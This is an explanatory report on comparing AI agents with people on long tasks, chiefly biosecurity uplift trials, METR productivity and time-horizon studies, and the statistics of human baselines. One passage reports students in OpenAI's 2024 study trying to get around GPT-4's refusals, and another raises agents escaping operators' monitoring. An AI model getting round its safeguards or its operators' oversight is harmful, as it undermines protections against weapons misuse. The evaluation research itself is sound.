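# Comparing AI agents with people on long tasks that use web search and databases

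## What these evaluations compare, and why

Evaluators often compare an AI model with people who have a search engine and other reference tools. A model's score of 50% on a set of virology questions means little without the score of a virologist, or of a student with a browser, on the same questions. Some of these comparisons measure ordinary usefulness, but many test for danger, above all whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Companies act on the results. In 2025, several developers released models with heightened safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a newswire notice of an international scientific review.

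### The systems and the human baseline

A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that is trained to predict text and can answer questions, write code and operate software. By itself it only takes in and returns text, so engineers put it inside a scaffold to let it act. The scaffold is a program that passes the model's output to tools, such as a search engine, a Python interpreter or a database, and hands back the results. It also keeps a memory of the work so far and stops the run when it reaches a limit on time or messages. The model and scaffold together make an agent, which takes an action, receives the result and continues towards a goal, sometimes for hundreds of steps. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, describes one test of work with DNA sequences. The company gave each agent Python, a command line, a web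 search service and local sequence databases, and ended the attempt after 1,000 messages or two and a half hours.

Without search and databases, an LLM has only what it learned in training. It cannot draw on a paper published later, and it may get a long exact string wrong, such as a gene sequence or a company's registration number. A search engine supplies current web pages, and specialized databases supply papers, exact gene sequences and the names of company directors. An agent can also combine these sources, for example by taking a gene's name from a paper, fetching the sequence and running a program on it, which are steps people carry out by hand.

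Some comparisons are lopsided because only one side can look things up. Reflection AI gave models its multiple-choice biology questions in a single turn, without tools. Participants in OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) used a version of GPT-4 that could not browse, so they had to do any searching themselves.

The human baseline is the measured performance of people on the same task, and its meaning depends on who they were and what they could use. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers therefore state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Calling a baseline "expert" can suggest more than the result supports. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared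 novices and models with experts who had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except LLMs and colleagues. The experts' scores are a fair measure of what a specialist can do quickly, but they probably underestimate what the same person could do in a day.

### Four conditions and an invented example

Most studies in this field compare some of the following four conditions, though few include them all. The scores are invented.

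| Condition | Who does the work | Resources | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice with the internet | A person without training in the field | Search engines, websites and databases, but no LLM | 10% |
| Novice with the internet and AI | A person without training in the field | The same, plus one or more LLMs | 30% |
| AI alone | A model, with no person helping | Whatever tools its scaffold provides | 45% |
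| Expert with the internet | A person with professional training in the field | Search engines, websites and databases, but no LLM | 35% |

These numbers support three conclusions, each about a different thing. AI triples the novice's score, from 10% to 30%, which shows how much a person gains from having the model. AI alone beats the expert, by 45% to 35%, which shows the model's own ability but not how much of it reaches the people who use the model. The same model scores 45% alone but 30% with a novice in charge. That gap shows how much is lost when the novice uses the model, and so how much the novice might still gain by learning to use it better or by handing it the whole task.

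None of the three shows whether anyone is in danger. For example, if the harmful act only works when a person gets at least 90% of it right, everyone in the table would fail at it.

Real results can come close to the invented pattern. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that assisted novices scored 25%, experts 33% and LLMs alone 49%. But the order changes from test to test. On questions about human pathogens, novices with the internet scored 10% and experts 31%, while assisted novices and the average LLM both scored 41%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, assisted novices scored 28% and the best single model 21%, so the person added something. The comparison also depends on which model represents "AI alone". The novices could consult several models and compare their answers, and the average of those models is much easier to beat than the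 best of them.

### Uplift as a difference between conditions

Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they receive AI in addition to the resources they already had. In the example, uplift is the assisted novice's 30% minus the internet-only novice's 10%, or 20 percentage points. The calculation does not use the results for AI alone or the expert.

The same gap can look larger or smaller depending on how it is calculated. If one group scores 30% and another 10%, the ratio of their scores is 3. The ratio of their odds, where the odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, is (0.30 ÷ 0.70) ÷ (0.10 ÷ 0.90), or about 3.9. The headline result of Zhang and colleagues is an odds ratio of 4.16, but they describe it as novices with LLMs being 4.16 times more accurate than novices without. A later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026),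 repeats that wording. The adjusted accuracies rise from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. The gain is large by either measure, though novices with LLMs still got more than four in five answers wrong.

To estimate uplift, researchers usually assign people at random to work with or without the AI. This design is also used outside weapons research. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, researchers assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of three LLMs or to a control group, then had them decide how to respond to a medical problem at home, with options ranging from staying there to calling an ambulance. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a difference in results can be attributed to the AI, provided the control group doesn't use it.

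The word "uplift" presumes a gain, but in some of these studies AI does not improve performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies, therefore call "human uplift study" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. Institutions also use the word differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research organisation RAND uses it for any increase in human performance from access to AI, the UK's AI safety institute associates it with harmful tasks and bad actors, and OpenAI has used it for the gain of one model version over another. From here on, uplift means the difference in performance between people with and without AI, which can be zero or negative.

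### Why the comparison is with search

The argument for an internet-only control group rests on marginal risk, meaning the risk that a technology adds to what society already bears. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to models that anyone can download in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, but it applies to any model. Most kinds of misuse already happen or could happen with existing tools, and some defences already exist. If a search engine would give the same person the same fact for the same effort, taking the model away leaves that person just as capable. Evaluations should therefore attribute to the model only the danger it adds to search. If the control group had neither the model nor the internet, the comparison would also attribute to the model what people could have found online.

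Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Language models can produce accurate information of this kind, but so can a web search, so an analyst who looks only at the model will reach a different conclusion from one who looks at both. Early work left out this comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information with possible harmful uses. The exercise had no control group, so nobody can tell whether the same people would have found the information with a search engine.

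Kapoor and colleagues propose measuring added risk as part of a six-step analysis: identify the threat and the people behind it, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. When they checked seven earlier analyses of misuse against these steps, they judged six incomplete. They add that the method covers only known kinds of misuse and that, because it does not weigh risks against benefits, it is not enough on its own for deciding whether to release a model.

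The principle has nonetheless become standard. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk and gives search engines as one comparison. OpenAI designed its 2024 study to measure improvement over existing resources, so the control group could use online databases, articles, search engines and what they already knew.

The main objection concerns the words "for the same effort". A project may be beyond most people even if every fact it needs is public, because the facts are scattered over hundreds of papers, some contradict others, and no paper explains why a particular attempt failed. A model that gathers the facts, puts them in order and diagnoses the failure may remove the real obstacle without revealing any secret. OpenAI partly agrees, noting that access to information is not enough to create a biological threat, and Kapoor and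 colleagues suggest that information may not be the main barrier. Both remarks tend to reassure, but they also mean that a list of public facts omits the hardest parts of the work.

The evidence on speed and troubleshooting is mixed. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved people time on written tasks that took 20 to 30 minutes each. Laboratory work is a better test of troubleshooting, because things go wrong there. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks in a real laboratory, half of them with the internet and half with the internet and LLMs. Only 5.2% of the LLM group and 6.6% of the other group finished the core sequence of tasks. But the LLM group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of it got through 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked.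 Completion rates alone would not have shown these differences. The differences matter if people who get further in eight weeks would finish in sixteen, but the trial could not show whether they would.

There is some reason to expect more from newer models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts and found that the mid-2025 models made serious mistakes in their advice that 2026 models no longer make. They think repeated feedback from a model could make a novice good enough at laboratory work to pose a potential threat. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of hands-on skill, since the simplest route to misuse needs only basic technique.

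The objection is a good argument against assuming that public facts are harmless, but a much weaker one against the comparison with search. People in an internet-only group can access all the public facts, so any advantage the assisted group has must come from something else, most likely speed and synthesis. To measure these, researchers only have to record time and partial progress as well as final success.

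A harder problem is that the baseline can change. Reflection AI also reasons from marginal risk, but measures its Beam model against other downloadable models. In its small trial, ten novices worked with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3, and no group had the internet alone. Most participants in both groups scored zero, which is somewhat reassuring, but the trial cannot show either model's uplift over search. The rival may well be the right comparison for a company deciding whether one more release changes anything, but over years this approach can hide a large total increase. Ten releases that each add three points to the one before, none of them worrying in itself, add thirty points over search. One of the experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem.

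### Help for a person, and work without one

These evaluations address two questions, and people often cite results on one as answers to the other. The first is how much AI helps a person who means harm, which evaluators test by comparing novices assisted by AI with novices who have only the internet. The second is how much an agent can do with little help, which they test by comparing AI alone with experts, or by asking how long a skilled person would need for the tasks an agent can finish.

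A small uplift does not imply a weak model, because trials like the laboratory trial measure a model's capability and people's ability to use it in combination. One of the trial's co-authors makes this point in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI agents. In that trial, 40% of the participants with LLMs never uploaded an image, though a photograph might have helped with troubleshooting. A strong score for AI alone also does not imply a large uplift, particularly for hands-on laboratory work.

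In 2024 OpenAI tested with human participants partly because it expected a person to get better information out of a model by adjusting the prompts and correcting mistakes. Two years later, Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs alone often did better than novices using them. Where that holds, a person with no skill in the field may get the best results by setting the goal and letting the agent work, and a trial in which novices steer every step would then understate what they could achieve. An agent that needs so little help also raises the concern of whether its operators can still monitor and stop it, even if no user is malicious. Reflection AI calls this risk loss of control and assesses it separately from biological weapons.

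## Choosing the people and what they may use

A claim that an agent works "at human level" is meaningful only if researchers specify who the people are, how long they have, what they are paid for, which tools they may use, and whether the comparison is with the average person or the best one. Changing any of these can change the conclusion, even when the agent's work stays the same.

### Who the people are

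Whether an agent performs at human level can depend on which professionals it is compared with. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on real tasks from the group's work against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met that standard on any task. But two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data centre.

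Studies also differ in whom they count as novices. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, participants had little laboratory experience, but 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. Zhang and colleagues gave their written biology questions to ten people from fields such as English, philosophy and political science. General ability also matters. In the laboratory trial's internet-only group, people who did better on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so recruits with higher scores would probably have produced a stronger baseline.

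Researchers often recruit whoever they can reach. In most of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, researchers found participants through partner organisations, social media or direct outreach. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants, the largest had nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. In studies of misuse, researchers also cannot recruit a sample of real attackers to check whether the volunteers resemble them.

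Even people with similar qualifications differ enough to affect the results. METR measures an agent's ability by the length of task it can finish, based on how long human testers worked on the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed those data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between testers would move the estimates by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The true value for an agent rated at four hours could then be anywhere from about 1.7 to 9.2 hours. But the estimates' growth rate from model to model changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis.

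### How long they have

In METR's *RE-Bench* (2024), whether people or AI agents scored higher depended on the time limit. METR had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. The experts improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat a strong reference solution in 24%.

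METR then compared the experts with agents built on 2024 models. When each side had two hours in total for a problem, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the agents. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than a person, which helped most at the start, when a person may still be reading the code. But the agents gained less from extra hours than the experts.

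METR's 32-hour score for the experts is the best result from four eight-hour attempts; nobody worked for 32 hours. Agents could likewise divide their hours among many short runs and keep the best one. This method suits problems with an automatic score, which makes the best attempt easy to identify. It is less informative about one person who spends four days on a problem and learns from each failure, or about work where the best attempt is hard to recognise.

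RE-Bench is now out of date as a measure of what agents can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimization tasks. People still do better on some work that calls for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A benchmark with only automatically scored problems would now miss most of the human advantage, however many hours it allowed.

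### What they earn their pay for

Most of the people who answered written questions for Zhang and colleagues were staff paid an hourly wage with no bonus for performance. The researchers regard this as a protection against cheating, because a correct answer earned nothing extra. But it also gave people little reason to keep going on a hard question, which may have lowered the scores of both groups. A bonus for correct answers would have encouraged more effort but also more cheating.

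Pay also affects who takes part. METR (2026) paid software developers $150 an hour in its first study of AI and productivity and $50 an hour in its second. It believes the lower rate contributed to a loss of participants, but that developers' growing reluctance to work without AI was a bigger cause.

When a study compares people and agents on cost, the wage assumed for people can decide the result. Hours are an awkward unit for agents because an operator can run many copies at once. According to The Decoder, a news site on AI, METR instead compared people and agents by the money they spent on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an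 hour.

Suppose an agent achieves the same gain for $1,500. A person would cost $2,400 for those 16 hours at $150 an hour, but only $800 at $50 an hour. METR calls its estimate very uncertain. The contributors also said they had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so counting only the productive hours would greatly understate what people cost.

### Which tools they may use, and whose score counts

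Human baselines used to come from people working without AI, but some researchers now let them use it. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can build a working agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices against contracts or helps a bank's customers. The builder has to question a simulated business user, explore the company's databases and tools, and write and improve the agent. The researchers then run the finished agent on new data.

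For the human baseline, two people attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, a coding agent, with the model Claude Opus 4.8. The agent being tested also ran on Opus 4.8, so the baseline compares a person with access to Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.8 working alone. A company would want this comparison when deciding whether it still needs a person in charge. The result is weak evidence of how a programmer would do without AI. Banning Claude Code would probably have lowered the human scores and given the agent a clearer lead.

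| Task | Weaker human attempt | Stronger human attempt | Agent, average of three builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Reviewing documents for compliance | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from sales records | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
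| Bank customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The result also depends on which person the agent is compared with. The agent beats the weaker person on four of the seven tasks, the average of the two people on three, and the stronger person on only one. Someone could use the same table to claim that the agent outperforms people on most tasks or that people outperform the agent on nearly all of them.

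The people's clearest advantage was in asking questions. They drew out 83% of the requirements the simulated user held back, against 59% for Opus 4.8 and 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models. Part of the difference in scores may come from the scaffold, because the people had Claude Code while the agent ran in a scaffold the researchers had written. When Srivastava and colleagues tried the newer Opus 5 in both, with the same instructions to test and improve its work, it scored 59.1% in Claude Code and 44.7% in their own scaffold. Claude Code also processed two to three times as much text, so that comparison was not on equal budgets either.

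With only two people per task, "the best human" means the better of two. The best of twenty would probably score higher, because a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptional, but the average would not tend to rise. Reports of a best score should therefore give the size of the group. An employer who wants to know what a typical worker gains can use the average, but the top of the range matters more if one success among many would-be attackers is enough to cause a disaster. Zhang and colleagues report both the average of each group and the average of its top half.

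### How well studies report these choices

Many published human baselines leave out details that readers need. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Only 49 give a human baseline, and only one of those states a time limit for the people. A missing limit may matter less there than it would have in RE-Bench, because questions about an image take much less time than engineering problems. Still, readers of the other 48 reports cannot tell whether people glanced at each image or studied it for ten minutes.

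Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines in a broader review, *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*. They concluded that current methods are not rigorous enough or documented well enough to reliably measure how people and models differ. Claims of "superhuman" performance often rest on such baselines.

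Their recommendations cover designing, running and reporting a baseline. Researchers should say which population the participants represent and recruit enough of them to detect a difference large enough to matter. People and models should face the same test items under comparable instructions, and the report should give the uncertainty in both scores. Most of this is ordinary practice in psychology and medicine. It is expensive, especially with a proper sample of virologists or machine learning engineers, which partly explains why some baselines have only two people per task.

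*STREAM (ChemBio)* adds requirements for chemical and biological tests. Developers should report any differences between the test people took and the one the model took. If they summarize the human results by something other than the average or the measure they used for the model, they should say why. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of reference, such as earlier models' scores or expert judgement. This last rule is useful for very long tasks, where paying enough experts to finish may be too expensive.

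### Keeping AI out of an internet-only group

An internet-only control group was easy to arrange when search engines returned only a list of links. Google now places an AI-written overview above many of its results, so a participant who only searches the web may still be reading LLM output. Researchers have dealt with this by telling participants not to use the overviews or by blocking them.

Zhang and colleagues relied on instructions, telling the control group not to use any LLM and to search through Google's "Web" tab, which shows links without the AI overview. The platform that provided the models logged every call, so they could see whether anyone in the control group used a model there. They could not see what people did elsewhere, and they acknowledge that some may have used other LLMs.

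Hong and colleagues supplied Chromebooks, which participants used to go online only during study hours. For the internet-only group, the researchers blocked LLMs on both the devices and the network. Participants could read discussion forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and the researchers also blocked email and messaging services so that nobody could get outside help. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group later reported occasionally using AI tools for help with the study, in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding those four did not change any conclusion.

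Leakage of this kind makes uplift look smaller than it is. Suppose novices score 10% with the internet and 30% with AI added, as in the invented example from the previous section. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI to full effect, the group averages 15%, and the measured uplift falls from 20 points to 15. The four people in the laboratory trial account for little more than 1% of their group's sessions, assuming they reported their use honestly, so the effect there must have been slight. When researchers rely on instructions alone, they have no comparable way to estimate how large the effect could be.

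Blocking requires supervised rooms and equipment, so it suits a laboratory trial better than a study that people complete at home. Blocking chatbot sites also doesn't remove AI overviews from a search engine's results page, so something on the device has to remove them. Strict blocking can also make the control group weaker than real internet users, who can post a question on a forum or email an acquaintance. The laboratory trial barred both groups from outside contact, but the assisted group could ask an LLM the same questions. That may exaggerate uplift for an ordinary learner, though perhaps not for an attacker who would be afraid to ask strangers.

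Neither method removes web pages that someone wrote with an LLM. It is also becoming less clear that evaluators should want an AI-free internet. Removing the overviews suits a measure of everything LLMs add to search as it was a few years ago. Leaving them in suits a decision about a single release, because it measures what the tested model adds to the search engine people use today, which already includes some free help from an LLM. Readers can't tell which comparison was made if a report mentions only "internet access".

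#### Leaked answers and the lack of blinding

People using search engines can also find the test itself. Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, are both partly or wholly public, and a few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues came across the full text of questions from them. The researchers stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early but kept LAB-Bench, where people could find few of the questions, and asked participants not to look at the answers. They had also given each test a code name to make it harder to look up.

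A leak may not help both groups equally. In the laboratory trial, people with LLMs searched the web less than people without them. If the same happens on a written test, the control group will come across more leaked answers and the measured uplift will shrink. An agent that can browse may also find the answers, which would inflate the score for AI alone. Private questions reduce the problem, and hands-on tasks mostly avoid it because participants still have to do the physical work, such as keeping cells alive.

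Participants always know which group they are in, because no placebo exists for an LLM. People with the LLM may try harder because they know they have the better tool, and those without it may give up sooner. Either effect would increase the measured uplift even if the model didn't improve their work.

In the study by Hong and colleagues, the control group, which had the internet but no LLMs, showed no sign of discouragement in its attendance or survey answers. All participants received four hours of training on LLMs before the random assignment, so the control group knew what it was missing. Between the second week and the eighth, that group became more convinced that LLMs would have helped, while people who had LLMs became less convinced that LLMs did help. Yet the two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, and 64 people in each attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

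Researchers can at least blind themselves. In the laboratory trial, the people who judged success did not know which group each participant was in. Zhang and colleagues kept the answers to the unpublished questions from the team members who collected the data, and showed them no results until collection was over. Paskov and colleagues say that standard remedies from other fields don't fully solve the problem of participants' expectations. They regard changes to the model during a trial as a separate problem, unique to LLMs. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' study, and they added it to the available tools. Only 11% of participants used it, and the researchers found no significant effect on the results.

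### When nobody will work without AI

All these precautions depend on some people agreeing to work without AI, which can no longer safely be assumed of software developers. In the first METR study, which used data from early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR began a second study in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Developers submitted tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

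This time, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had ruled out AI.

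The study was therefore losing the people and tasks for which AI helped most. Random assignment cannot fix this, because it only balances the tasks that developers submit. METR suggests running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and going back to giving everyone the same fixed task. METR could also assign each developer to one condition for the whole study. That would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the rules, but more of those who like AI would probably decline to take part.

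METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active human time to make the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training, run as fast as possible. The task is related to one in RE-Bench.

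People with Fable 5 needed roughly 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8. This refers to human working time, not to how fast the final script ran. It counts only active time, so it leaves out any time the agent works while its user does something else. METR presents the work as an unpolished note, and a single optimization task is weak evidence for a general claim about research. The method looks promising because participants don't have to give up AI and can't choose tasks to suit the tool.

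The drawback is that this comparison measures only how much better one model is than another. Suppose that Opus 4.6 had already made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI. If the two gains multiply, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast as they were without AI. But the pilot had no group without AI, so it could not measure the first gain, and doing so will become harder as fewer people are willing to work without AI. A series of such studies could therefore miss a large total gain that builds up in small steps, which is known as the "boiling frog" problem.

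The choice of a fixed task matters too, because people change what they do once they have AI. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the speed-up on the tasks they do now, and the increase in the value of their work. It argues that the increase in value will usually lie between the two speed-ups.

An invented example shows why. A researcher used to spend seven hours a day on debugging, where AI does not help, and one hour drawing charts, which AI makes ten times faster. With AI, the same work takes 7.1 hours, a speed-up of about 1.1. The researcher now spends four hours on each, which would take 4 + 40 = 44 hours without AI, a speed-up of 5.5. The true gain is more than 1.1, because the researcher chose the new mix over the old one, but less than 5.5, because few of the extra charts were worth drawing by hand. A fixed task would show no gain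 if it consisted of debugging and a tenfold gain if it consisted of charts.

Testing every new model against the same old one can keep a series of studies connected. Paskov and colleagues list saved versions of models among the remedies their interviewees proposed. If Opus 4.6 remained available in its original form, later trials could all use it as the control, and small gains between releases would add up to a visible total. The trials would still not measure how Opus 4.6 compares with a person using a search engine.

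## Scoring plans for harmful acts

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so some ask for a written plan instead. In a planning study, people with and without AI write plans for a harmful project, or one difficult part of it, and specialists score them. This tests more than short questions do, because a plan has to fit many steps together and one wrong step can spoil the rest. But nobody carries out the plan, so the score is only an expert's judgement of whether it would work.

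### How a planning study works

For its 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 100 people it could trust with dangerous material. All were US citizens or permanent residents who had passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. Fifty were experts with a doctorate in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university course in biology.

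OpenAI then randomly assigned half of each cohort to use only the internet and the other half to use the internet and GPT-4. It assigned experts and students separately so that chance could not put most of the experts in one group. The company told the internet-only participants that it would disqualify anyone who used generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. A supervisor also watched the experts' screens.

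Next, participants receive a scenario and a time limit. In some studies, the scenario describes an imagined attacker with a goal and certain resources, and participants have days or weeks to write one complete plan. OpenAI set five shorter research tasks, one for each stage of making and using a biological weapon, and allowed five hours for all of them. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so nobody could combine the answers into instructions for a single weapon.

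Specialists then score the answers against a rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain and how much each item is worth. They aren't told which answers had help from AI. In OpenAI's study, a virologist from Gryphon Scientific, the biosecurity firm that wrote the tasks, scored each answer. A second expert confirmed the score, and an automated grader also checked it. Such blinding is probably imperfect, because the participants with GPT-4 tended to write longer answers and an experienced grader might notice.

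Finally, the researchers compare the groups, usually by average score and sometimes by how many people pass a level that would cause concern.

Most planning studies are small because people with doctorates are expensive to hire, security precautions cost money, and more people learn about weapons with every study. OpenAI considered the last of these when it chose its sample size.

### The RAND and OpenAI studies of 2024

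Two studies from early 2024 set the pattern for later work, though the models they tested are long out of date. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND had 36 people play attackers in teams of three. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. Each person could spend up to 80 hours over seven weeks. Specialists then scored the feasibility of each team's plan on a nine-point scale.

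Teams with one LLM scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had major flaws with or without AI. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the LLMs of the time did not measurably improve such plans.

The study's 36 participants worked in teams of three, and each team wrote one plan. With 12 plans across three conditions, each condition had only about four, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. The teams also used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

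OpenAI tested more people, each working alone. It measured accuracy (whether an answer contained the key steps), completeness (whether it contained the details needed to carry them out), innovation, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

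GPT-4 appeared to help experts more than students, but the two cohorts used different versions of it. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version and spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal, compared with 1% of the experts'. So the study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of refusals.

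The research version may also help explain why OpenAI reached a slightly different conclusion from RAND. OpenAI suggests other reasons, including its larger sample, different scoring, much shorter tasks and use of individuals instead of teams.

### What 25 people per group can show

A gain of 0.88 points could have come from chance alone, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose that accuracy scores within each group have a standard deviation of 2 points, so that a typical participant is about 2 points above or below the average. This figure is an assumption. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages is

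√(2²/25 + 2²/25) = √0.32 ≈ 0.57 points.

The standard error is roughly how much the measured difference would vary if OpenAI repeated the study with new people. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error of 0.57, or about 1.1 points. The experts' gain of 0.88 points is smaller than this margin, so the interval around it, about −0.2 to +2.0 points, includes zero.

"Not significant" therefore means that the data are compatible with no effect, but they are also compatible with a gain of two points, which would be large on a ten-point scale. If GPT-4 truly raised experts' scores by 0.88 points, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about a third of the time. OpenAI would have needed about 81 people per group to detect that gain four times out of five, and about 1,000 per group to detect the students' gain of 0.25 as often.

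OpenAI's result also depended on how many comparisons it made. When there is no effect, a test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. Across ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. OpenAI compared several outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts, so it used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With ten tests, each result would have to be significant at the 0.5% level. OpenAI says in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. If the footnote refers to the experts, their scores must have varied a little less than the 2 points assumed above.

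Statisticians designed such corrections to prevent false alarms, but OpenAI points out that in a test meant to warn of danger, missing a real effect may be much worse than raising a false alarm. Reporting the whole interval partly solves this problem, because readers can then see how large an effect the study could not rule out.

Even with a bigger sample, nobody would know how many points of improvement would make an attack more likely. OpenAI tried to address this by counting the people who scored at least 8 out of 10. On almost every task, more people reached that level with GPT-4 than without it, though again the differences were not significant. Very few people scored 9 or 10 on any task except the one about choosing an idea.

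### From novices to trained biologists

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has since run a series of planning trials for its releases. In 2025 it tested whether Claude could help people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic recruited groups of eight to ten people through two contracting companies. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan, which the consultancy Deloitte graded with a detailed rubric.

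With nine people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is about one standard deviation, nearly twice as wide as in OpenAI's study. Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the safety report it published with Claude Opus 4, drew on this trial and several other tests. Anthropic could not rule out that the model helped enough to require stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

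The company then began testing people who already had scientific training. It ran virology trials for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Its most detailed results appear in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The participants were biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence. Each had 16 hours of working time to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult procedure that scientists had already published.

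Graders used a 96-point rubric. They also checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number of people or runs | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview as an agent, alone | 5 | 4.0 |

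Six more biologists had only the internet, and Anthropic reports that the group with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols. Readers of the card's chart put the average score at 0.64 of the available points with the model and 0.37 without it, though at least one reads the internet-only score as 0.27. With groups of 12 and 6, a difference again has to be about one standard deviation to count as significant.

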